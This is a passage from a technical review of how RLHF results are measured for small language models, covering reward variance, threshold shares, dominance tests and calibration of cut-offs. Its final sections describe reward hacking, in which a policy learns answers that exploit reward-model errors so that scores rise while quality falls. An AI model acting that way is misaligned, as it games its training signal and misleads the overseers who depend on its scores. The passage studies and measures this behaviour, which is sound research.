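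Repeated training runs provide some evidence for this view. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained GPT-2 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with a version that penalizes changes to the policy more heavily where several reward models disagree. They then scored the policies with a separate, larger reward model. The average scores, 0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 for the modified version, did not differ significantly. But the variance across runs was 0.076 with ordinary PPO and 0.012 with the modified version, and 29% and 5% of the policies, respectively, scored below the starting model. Since the averages were similar, the narrower spread did mean fewer bad outcomes. However, each outcome is a policy's average score, so the result concerns the reliability of the training method, and a policy from a reliable method may still write some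 very bad answers.

Variance also treats both ends of the scale alike. Removing unusually good answers reduces it just as removing unusually bad ones does.

### Other reasons why scores bunch together

Optimization can narrow the spread by making a policy repeat itself, whether or not the reward model is right about quality. The exact solution of the RLHF objective reweights the SFT model's answers by exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the SFT model writes two answers equally often and the reward model scores them 0 and 2, so the within-prompt variance is 1. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time and the variance falls to 0.42. With β at 0.5, these figures are 98% and 0.07. The calculation is the same whether or not the higher-scoring answer is good. That answer could be a stock phrase like the film recommendation that Ramamurthy and colleagues' unpenalized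 policy learned to insert.

Successful optimization can also widen the spread, so a wider spread after PPO is not in itself a sign of failure. If the SFT model writes the higher-scoring answer only 1% of the time, the variance starts at 0.04. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes that answer 7% of the time, and the variance rises to 0.26.

Some scores have a ceiling. If scores must lie between 0 and 1 and their mean is μ, their variance cannot exceed μ(1 − μ). This limit is 0.25 for a mean of 0.5, but less than 0.05 for a mean of 0.95. As the mean approaches the ceiling, the spread has to shrink, even if the answers differ in ways that matter to people.

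Length limits can have a similar effect when unfinished answers get a fixed low score, such as the −1 used by Huang and colleagues. If an SFT model often runs past the limit, its scores are a mixture of −1s and ordinary values. Once the policy learns to stop in time, the −1s disappear and the spread may narrow sharply. Stopping in time is useful, but the text before the stop may be no better. Sampling settings also affect the spread. A model that always picks the most probable next token gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so its within-prompt variance is zero even before RLHF.

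### Measuring bad answers and variety directly

Claims about reliability concern the worst answers, which lower quantiles measure directly. A researcher could sample 20 answers to each prompt from the SFT model and 20 from the policy, find the 10th percentile of each set's scores, and average the change over prompts. The offsets cancel because each subtraction compares scores on the same prompt. A lower quantile of scores pooled across prompts may mainly pick out prompts with low offsets. In the two-prompt example, the lowest score on each prompt rises by 1.5 and the highest falls by 0.5, which describes the trade much better than the variance does.

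Diversity has to be measured in the text, because two different answers can have the same score. A simple method is to count the different answers among the 20 samples, or to measure how many words they share. Measures that combine all prompts, such as Distinct-1, can miss some repetition, because a policy with one fixed answer per prompt may still use many different words across a varied test set. In Haque and colleagues' Pythia-410M run on TinyStories, Distinct-1 fell while the scores became less spread out. This is compatible with more repetition, but the drop is small and comes from one training run.

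A lower quantile still depends on the accuracy of the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives a high score to a false answer that sounds confident, that answer will not be among the lowest-scoring ones, so someone also needs to read a sample of the answers.

### A tighter distribution from GPT-2

*RLHF-Aligned Open LLMs*, a preprint posted in June 2025 without peer review, treats a narrower spread of rewards as evidence of better answers. The paper is mainly a survey but also reports an experiment called SAWYER with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 112,097 instruction examples and then ran PPO on prompts from a public collection of about 15,000 examples. On 100 held-out prompts, the policy scored between 2.4 and 2.5. The preprint describes these scores as a "tighter, higher-centered mass" and concludes that quality improved and variance fell.

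The main result is a 30% rise in mean reward over the SFT model, but that percentage depends on where zero is on the scale. The policy's scores, 2.4 to 2.5, are fairly close to the top of the normalized scale, which ends at 3. If that range covers individual answers rather than averages, the reward model gave almost the same score to answers to 100 varied prompts. Uniformly good answers could produce this pattern, but so could repetitive answers or a reward model near its maximum score.

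The reward model's training data make it plausible that its scores hit a ceiling or follow a crude rule. The researchers trained it on 76,117 comparisons and validated it on 19,030, using answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, OPT-IML and DaVinci, which differ greatly in strength. A reward model can often pick the better answer in such pairs from fluency or style, without learning the finer distinctions that matter between two answers from GPT-2. SAWYER's reward model was over 98% accurate on its training pairs. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with one another only 73% of the time, which suggests SAWYER's pairs were much easier to judge.

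The reward model also got worse on new pairs as training continued. Its validation loss rose from 0.1713 after one pass through the data to 0.2471 after two. If this is the usual pairwise loss, the typical probability the model gave the correct choice fell from about 84% to 78%. The preprint calls this slight overfitting and describes the model's performance as robust, but gives no validation accuracy.

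The preprint claims that PPO preserved diversity and fluency, but it reports no measure of diversity for the SFT model or the policy. It also acknowledges "occasional coherence lapses" in the policy's answers. Its only comparison with human ratings covers 200 samples and finds a correlation of 0.82 between those ratings and an AI critic's scores. This measures how closely the critic agrees with people, so it doesn't show that people preferred the policy's answers or that the reward model ranked them correctly.

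A test of 100 prompts can miss rare failures. With one answer per prompt, a fault that occurs in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of not appearing. SAWYER's narrow spread of rewards is therefore weak evidence that the policy avoids very bad answers, even setting aside doubts about what its scores measure.

### Learning depends on a spread of scores

Before training, low within-prompt reward variance is a disadvantage. Reinforcement learning favours answers that score better than expected, so if all the likely answers score nearly the same, the policy has almost no signal to learn from.

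*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a mathematical proof of this effect. Let V be the within-prompt variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

when other quantities, such as the KL penalty and the maximum answer length, stay fixed. Cutting V to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, however accurately the reward model ranks answers. It is only a lower bound, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. The proof also assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, neither of which is available in practice.

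The same paper tested the theory in experiments that started from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth in place of human preferences. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a flattened version of the ground truth, which ranked all answers correctly but gave them similar scores.

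| Reward used for training | Within-prompt variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% policy answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% policy answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, no policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
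| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The deliberately flattened ground-truth reward raised the ground-truth score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a proxy worked better than the unflattened ground truth as a training reward, but with longer training the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass, within-prompt variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in ground truth. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in ground truth, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six rewards, the five proxies and the flattened ground truth, so their exact size means little.

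In the table, the proxy that learned only from UltraFeedback answers ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs from the Pythia policy. SAWYER's reward model likewise learned from other models' answers, so its training accuracy is a poor guide to how well it ranked GPT-2's answers.

A large spread does not make up for wrong rankings, which is why RM-Gemma-2B's large proxy gain brought no matching gain in ground truth. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest of the four public reward models in that experiment on a standard accuracy benchmark, at 65.4 against 90.9 for the best. But the most accurate reward model was not always the most effective, and the best choice differed between starting policies.

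Researchers can change the variance of the scores without changing any answers. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) stretch the scores in a group of answers while keeping their mean, their order and the limits of the scale. For three equally likely answers that score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, their method gives 0, 0.5 and 1, which makes the variance 25 times larger. Researchers therefore need to put scores from different reward models on a common scale before comparing their spreads, as the Pythia experiments did.

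### A judge that gave almost everything full marks

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows what scores look like when a judge reaches its ceiling. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to answer science questions. The reward came from a judge model that checked each answer against a list of written criteria, so this was not RLHF. Some judges wrote out their verdicts, while others were "probes", small classifiers trained on GPT-4o labels to read a verdict from a language model's internal activity.

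The policy learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean score from each answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Late in training, the researchers examined eight groups of four answers for each of three judges. GPT-4o separately scored the trained policies on 100 other questions, on which the starting policy had scored 0.232.

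| Judge | Mean reward | Standard deviation within groups | Groups with all rewards above 0.95 | Policy's score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 | 0.594 |

The 8-billion-parameter probe gave the highest mean reward with almost no spread, but GPT-4o gave the policy trained with it the lowest score. One of that policy's answers, which GPT-4o scored at zero, contained repeated fragments of chat formatting. On a fixed set of answers, the probe agreed with GPT-4o slightly better than the 1.7-billion-parameter probe did. But once it gave nearly every answer full marks, its scores provided little basis for ranking them. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this, because it can enlarge differences of a few ten-thousandths that may be only noise.

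Xie and colleagues offer saturation only as a possible explanation. They trained one policy per judge and examined few groups. The policy trained with the saturated judge still improved greatly on its starting point, and the widest spread didn't lead to the best policy. But their result is a clear counterexample to the idea that high, narrowly spread rewards show that answers are good.

### Reward models that disagree

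The spread of one reward model's scores also doesn't show how certain those scores are. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models with the same settings on about 50,000 preference pairs and had them score the same answers from four test sets. The average variance across the ten scores was above 4 in every set, a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred, so disagreements of this size can matter.

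The reward models were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, as Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) explain in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, an earlier version of the work. Different offsets could therefore explain such a result without any real disagreement. To check for this, the later study also compared the ten models' score differences between the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt. These differences also varied substantially, so the models disagreed about how much better one answer was than another.

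The ten reward models shared one frozen 2-billion-parameter language model and differed only in the final layer, which produced the score. Scores from ten completely separate models could differ in more ways. But the final layers trained together for only half a pass through the data, so some of the differences between their scores may be left over from random starting values. The exact amount of variation may not carry over to other reward models.

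A policy usually trains against only one reward model, although some projects combine several. Even if the policy's answers all score close to 2.4 under that model, their scores under another reward model trained on the same data with the same settings might spread over several points.

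## What does the share of answers above a threshold show?

A reader who doesn't know a reward model's scale learns little from a mean of −1.15 or a standard deviation of 3.48. Some studies therefore choose a cut-off score, call every answer above it helpful or harmless, and report the percentage of these answers. A claim that 66% of a model's answers were helpful is easy to understand.

Outliers also have a limited effect on the share of answers above a threshold. If one of 50 test answers is garbled and scores 40 points lower than usual, the mean falls by 0.8 points, which is more than all but one of the gains in Haque and colleagues' fifteen runs. The share above the threshold falls by at most 2 percentage points.

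Outliers have little effect on the share because it ignores how far each answer's score is from the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0, raising an answer's score from −0.1 to 0.1 increases the share, but raising it from −6 to −0.1 does not. A policy could therefore turn gibberish into almost acceptable answers without changing the share, or raise the share sharply by slightly improving borderline answers.

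### How the result depends on the cut-off

If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share above a cut-off t is

share = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose training raises the mean from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Share above 1 | Share above −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
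| Before training | 0 | 1 | 16% | 84% |
| After training | 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 77% |

After training, the share of acceptable answers more than doubles with a cut-off of 1, stays at 69% with a cut-off of −0.5, and falls with a cut-off of −1. All three results are correct, because the policy now writes more very good answers and more very bad ones. The share above 1 reflects only the increase in very good answers, while the share above −1 reflects only the increase in very bad ones.

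If two models' scores are normally distributed with different standard deviations, their shares of answers above a cut-off are equal at exactly one cut-off, where the model with the larger share changes. Sometimes that cut-off is too extreme to matter. In Haque and colleagues' Pythia-410M run on TinyStories, the mean score rose and the standard deviation fell. If those scores were normally distributed, the policy would have the larger share at every cut-off below about 4.2, and only about 2% of answers would score higher than that.

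The size of the lead would still vary greatly with the threshold. The share above −4 would rise from 47% to 62%, the share above 0 from 15% to 20%, and the share above 4 would stay at about 2%. A researcher could report the same training run as a gain of 15 percentage points, 5 points or almost none.

### One cut-off for every prompt

A single cut-off also requires scores to be comparable between prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. With a cut-off of zero, one of the two human-written summaries from Huang and colleagues' study would pass and the other would fail, even if people found both equally good.

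Offsets can also hide an improvement. Suppose the scores of a policy's answers to one prompt rise from 1 to 2, passing a cut-off of 1.5. An equally valid reward model might score every answer to that prompt 3 points lower. The scores would then rise from −2 to −1 and stay below the cut-off, so the share of answers above it would not reflect the improvement.

*InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 answers to each of 10 random prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and compared each answer's score with its rank among the 100. The relationship between score and rank differed from prompt to prompt, so a threshold that accepts the top third of answers to one prompt might accept most answers to another. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a policy handles some prompts better than others.

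### Comparing the whole distribution

Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by plotting the share above every possible one. Write S(t) for the share of answers that score above t. The policy's curve dominates the SFT model's if

S_policy(t) ≥ S_SFT(t) for every t,

and is higher for at least one t. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. When it holds, no cut-off can favour the SFT model. The policy's mean must be higher too, because the difference in means equals the area between the curves:

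μ_policy − μ_SFT = ∫ [S_policy(t) − S_SFT(t)] dt.

If the curves cross, the plot shows where each model leads, and readers can decide which part of the scale matters to them.

Dominance is a demanding standard, and curves from small samples can cross by chance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses tests of "almost" dominance, which tolerate small violations. It also favours second-order dominance, which is more sensitive to very low scores. This compares the models' average shortfall below t,

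E[max(t − r, 0)],

which counts an answer above t as zero and an answer below t by its distance from t. One model dominates another at second order if its average shortfall is no greater at any t, and smaller at some t. In the normal example, the average shortfall below −1 rises from 0.08 to 0.26, so the trained model doesn't dominate the original despite its higher mean. The original doesn't dominate either, because its lower mean gives it the greater shortfall at high values of t.

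Offsets between prompts still affect these curves when they pool scores from many prompts. Researchers can remove the offsets by subtracting the SFT model's score from the policy's on each prompt, then plotting the share of prompts whose change exceeds each value d. The height at d = 0 is the share of prompts on which the policy scored higher. Drug trials use a similar plot. The US FDA suggests in its guidance on patients' own reports of their health that researchers can plot the percentage of patients who reach each degree of change, which avoids having to define who has benefited.

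### Cut-offs applied to OPT-350M

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) reports both the mean score and the share above a threshold for the same answers, so readers can compare the two. Pant trained OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model from Meta, with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning. The results are therefore not evidence about PPO, but the same measurement problems arise.

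All the training data came from HH-RLHF. One version of the model was trained with SFT on the preferred answers, one with DPO, and one with SFT followed by DPO. These versions and the base model answered 50 prompts from the harmlessness part of the data and 50 from the helpfulness part. Pant chose harmlessness prompts that contained "kill", "murder" or "rape", and limited all answers to 50 tokens.

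A public reward model then scored the answers, typically between −10 and +3. After inspecting a range of samples, Pant chose to count an answer to a harmful prompt as harmless if it scored at least −3, and an answer to a helpfulness prompt as helpful if it scored above −2.

| Model | Harmless share | Mean score, harmful prompts | Helpful share | Mean score, helpfulness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
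| Base | 42% | −3.60 | 22% | −2.89 |
| SFT | 48% | −3.52 | 56% | −1.32 |
| DPO | 36% | −3.58 | 46% | −2.35 |
| SFT+DPO | 44% | −3.68 | 66% | −1.15 |

On harmful prompts, SFT+DPO has the worst mean but the second-best share, while DPO alone has the second-best mean and the worst share. SFT+DPO has a lower mean than the base model but a larger share above −3, so by the area formula its share must be smaller than the base model's at some other cut-off. If Pant had chosen that cut-off, the base model would have had the larger share.

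Neither ranking is reliable with so few prompts. SFT+DPO gave 22 harmless answers and the base model gave 21, and the 95% interval for SFT+DPO's 44% share runs from about 31% to 58%. Pant reports this one-answer difference as a 4.76% improvement and claims in the abstract that SFT+DPO outperforms the other models on all metrics, although SFT alone has a higher harmless share. Even SFT leads the base model by only three answers. If the two models differed only on those three prompts, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.25.

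The rise in helpful answers, from 11 with the base model to 33 with SFT+DPO, is too large to be sampling noise. Even if no prompt received a helpful answer from both models, which is the least favourable case for a paired test, chance would produce such a gap only about once in a thousand tests. But most of the gain came from SFT. Adding DPO raised the number from 28 to 33, and even if SFT+DPO did at least as well as SFT alone on every prompt, the p-value for that increase would be 0.06. A larger test is therefore needed to support Pant's conclusion that DPO adds value after SFT.

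The gain also looks larger when measured from the base model than it would from an SFT baseline. Pant notes that several of the base model's answers were empty, incomplete or irrelevant and received very low scores, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer at all. These low scores also cast doubt on the harmlessness labels, because an empty reply to a question about murder is harmless but is labelled harmful if its score is low enough.

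### A scorer trained on the policy's data

OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, which documents the reward model that Pant used, lists HH-RLHF among the model's four training datasets. The three trained versions of OPT-350M learned from the same dataset, so the reward model was not independent of their training.

DPO doesn't use this reward model's scores, so the policy could not learn to exploit its errors directly, as it can in PPO. But the policy and the reward model could learn the same quirks of the data. If HH-RLHF's annotators favoured a reassuring tone, for example, the policy might learn to write in that tone and the reward model to score it highly, whether or not other people found the answers more helpful. Pant took the test prompts from a held-out part of HH-RLHF, but this doesn't remove quirks that run through the whole dataset. A reward model trained on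 other people's judgements would be a more independent check.

OpenAssistant reports that the scorer picks the preferred of two answers to the same prompt in 69.25% of HH-RLHF comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The documentation's example of detecting toxic text also compares two replies, checking that a kind reply scores higher than an abusive one to the same question. The documentation gives no score below which an answer counts as toxic, so Pant had to find one by inspection. Pant doesn't report how often the resulting labels agreed with a person's reading of the answers.

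### What gives a cut-off its meaning

Researchers should set the cut-off before they see the results, because otherwise they may, even unintentionally, choose one that favours the model they hope will win. The FDA does not consider success criteria credible if researchers set them after learning which patients received which treatment.

They also need evidence other than the score that answers above the cut-off are acceptable and those below it are not. The FDA asks for an "anchor", a measure that is easier to interpret than the score, and does not accept a cut-off based only on the spread of scores. For language models, the natural anchor is people's judgement of whether an answer is acceptable.

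Ordinary preference data lack this judgement. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that the better of two answers may still be bad. Their solution is to let annotators reject both. The statistical model treats rejection as another option, with a score of zero, so that the probability of choosing answer a over rejection is

P(a preferred to rejection) = σ(R(x, a)).

An answer scores above zero if people would accept it more often than they would reject it. People may set a higher standard for a factual question than for a story, and the reward model learns to account for this in its scores. The same cut-off can work for every prompt because adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores would change the predicted rejections. Rho and Lee tested the method with a 270-million-parameter model, but they simulated the annotators with a sentiment classifier, so the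 test doesn't show how well a reward model can learn real people's standards.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected human labels for a larger, 7-billion-parameter policy. Annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and also ranked pairs of answers by harmfulness. The researchers used both kinds of data to train a cost model, which works like a reward model but gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Its loss includes the term

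−log σ(s · C(x, y)),

where C is the cost and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. This term pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

Training with labels doesn't guarantee that the boundary ends up in the right place. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports a test of this cost model on 1,000 labelled answers. The model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also classified 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. It therefore classified only 4.4% of the answers as safe, while people had labelled 46.6% as safe. The researchers were promoting a rival cost model, so an independent test would be useful, but an error of this size would make the share of answers classified as safe almost meaningless.

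In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels, and used it with policies of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their method limits the probability of accepting a policy whose mean cost exceeds a chosen threshold. This guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, and comparisons alone don't determine which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

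Other researchers have checked scores against direct judgements of quality. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of larger models, three annotators rated each test answer from 1 to 7. The developers found that reward scores matched these ratings well overall, and concluded that they could interpret the score of a single answer. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), experts chose 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. A 32-billion-parameter reward model, scoring from 1 to 9, generally gave the good answers more than 5 and the bad ones less. This directly tests a mid-scale cut-off but leaves out borderline answers, where mistakes are most likely. None of these studies applies a cut-off that meets both conditions to a small model before and after RLHF.

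The labelling need not be extensive. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that 100 labels from the task at hand reduced a judge model's calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true. But those labels recorded whether answers were correct, and people may agree less about whether an answer is acceptable.

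With labels for acceptability, a researcher could fit

P(acceptable) = σ(a · r + b),

where r is the reward score and a and b are constants. For a positive a, answers that score above −b/a are more likely to be acceptable than not. The average of these probabilities could also replace the threshold share, so that a near miss would no longer count as a complete failure.

### Cut-offs that shift with training

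A cut-off that works for the SFT model's answers may not work for the trained policy's. Let p be the true share of acceptable answers, s the share of acceptable answers that pass the cut-off, and f the share of unacceptable answers that pass it. The measured share is then

q = s · p + f · (1 − p).

Suppose 50% of a policy's answers are good, and 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones score above the threshold. The measured share is then 60%. If the policy learns to write bad answers that score well, so that 50% of the bad answers score above the threshold, the measured share rises to 70%, although the true share of good answers is still 50%.

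Rho and Lee saw a similar effect when they selected answers by score without training the policy further. When the policy generated one answer per prompt, 104 unacceptable answers passed the cut-off of zero. When it generated 32 per prompt and they kept the highest-scoring one, 210 unacceptable answers passed, although the average quality of the selected answers improved. Choosing the highest score also favours answers that the reward model has overrated. They reduced the number to 63 by generating the answers in two batches of 16 and requiring a higher score.

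The error can also make a trained model look worse than it is. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), people rated texts that an automatic classifier had scored above 0.75 for toxicity. When strong measures had been taken to reduce a model's toxicity, they judged most of its texts above this cut-off to be non-toxic. As toxic texts become rarer, the classifier's mistakes can make up a larger share of the texts it flags. Researchers therefore need human labels for the trained policy's answers as well as for the SFT model's.

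## When does the score rise while the answers get worse?

When a policy learns thoroughly enough to write bad answers that score well, its score rises while its answers get worse. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking. Researchers often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

### How training finds the reward model's errors

An answer's proxy score can be written as its true quality plus the reward model's error. The same holds for averages, so

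change in mean score = change in mean quality + change in mean error.

Quality falls during training whenever the mean error grows faster than the mean score. For example, if the mean score rises by 2 points and the mean error by 3, quality has fallen by 1.

Selecting answers by score is enough to raise their average error. Suppose a policy writes ten equally good answers and the reward model's errors are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer's score will be about 1.5 too high on average, although the answer is no better than the other nine. Reinforcement learning similarly makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether the score reflects merit or a favourable error.

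Gao and colleagues calculate how much of a high score is real when quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. The real share of an answer's lead over the average is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If answer quality and the score's random error have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but quality still rises with it, so random errors of this kind can't explain why selecting high-scoring answers would make quality decline.

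For answers to get worse while the score rises, the reward model's errors must grow as training continues. A reward model learns from a limited set of answers, and its scores for very different answers are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favour longer answers because they were better in its training data. A policy can then write answers longer than any in those data, past the point where extra length helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process more generally. Early in training, high scores correspond to real quality, but strong optimization pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model's data barely covered, and the scores for these answers depend mainly on superficial features.

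### Choosing the best of n answers

Developers can also optimize against a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they keep the highest-scoring of n answers to a prompt, as Rho and Lee did with 32. A larger n means stronger optimization. The distance from the original policy follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm and the unit of KL is the nat. This gives 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers, 3.2 for the best of 64 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

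Gao and colleagues list the answers that this method selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. For this riddle, the selected answer with the highest gold score was one about a pothole, which the proxy picked from 30,000 candidates.

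### The gold score rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues started with a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy that had already gone through SFT. They optimized it against proxies of many sizes, using both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. The researchers scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

They describe the gold score as a function of d = √KL. For best-of-n sampling,

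R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon the gains run out.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β),

where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

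d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gold score is β times d.

In an invented example, a reinforcement-learning run has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, and its proxy score rises by 0.5 for each unit of d. The example uses a constant rate because the proxy scores in the experiment eventually rose roughly in a straight line with d.

| KL | d | Gain in proxy score | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
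| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 7.5 | 0.88 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 10.0 | 0 |

As KL rises from 25 to 100, the proxy gain doubles, but the gold gain is the same at 100 as at 25. At 100 the policy is past its best but still well ahead of the SFT model, and it does not lose all of that lead until KL reaches 403. A study that compares only the final policy with the SFT model could therefore find a real improvement and miss that an earlier checkpoint was better.

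The best-of-n formula has passed the stricter test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. They also checked whether the reinforcement-learning formula, fitted to the early part of each run, predicted the rest. That formula probably fails near the start of training, because it implies an infinitely steep rise in the gold score at d = 0. It is therefore a poor guide to the very short runs common in small-model studies.

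### What changes the peak

Larger reward models allowed higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit proxies of every size, but β fell as the proxies grew. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from a KL of 55 to a KL of about 400 and raise the gold score there from 1.5 to 3.0. A modest difference between reward models can therefore greatly change how far a policy can be optimized before its gold score starts to fall.

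More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped less than collecting more. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, with no change in the gold score. One pass through 8,000 comparisons brought it down to 0.655. The gold model's labels contained no random disagreement, so a project with human labels may need more comparisons.

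The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started higher and gained less, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The comparison is weak evidence about a 70-million-parameter policy because it covers only two sizes, both above a billion parameters. Still, it suggests that being weak does not by itself prevent a small policy from raising its proxy score while its answers get worse.

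In this experiment, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at any given KL but did not improve its gold score. The penalty kept the policy from drifting further, much as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

KL also isn't a common scale for comparing methods. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, and its gold score peaked at a higher KL. A policy can move far from its starting point through changes unrelated to quality, while a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, although PPO began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher gold score.

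### How much optimization can a small dataset support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit, so moving further from the SFT model can still help while K is below log M. Once K is above log M, the data are the limiting factor.

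The law comes from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 min[K, log(1 + 2pM)]).

The two limits have separate causes. A policy that moves K nats from a starting policy independent of the rewards can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data provide no information about the other answers, so the policy can at most find the best of those 2pM.

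Suppose a small project has 1,000 comparisons. If every answer in them were relevant to every prompt, the data limit would be log 2,001, or 7.6 nats, and the gain could not exceed 3.9σ, however much the model was optimized. If only 1% were relevant, the limits would fall to 3.0 nats and 2.5σ. With 100,000 comparisons and 1% relevance, the limits return to 7.6 nats and 3.9σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by less than 60%.

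PPO may use many nats without approaching the maximum gain, so these figures don't show when to stop it. The formula also gives only an upper limit. With a flawed reward model, the gold score can peak well below that limit and then fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the answers. For each proxy, they varied n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold gain on 128 new prompts.

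For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on M itself explained only 57%. When the researchers added random disagreement that reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted this proxy slightly better than √log M. √log M fitted clearly better only for the two larger proxies. The choice between √log M and log M hardly matters for a small project, since both imply that each further gain takes many times more data.

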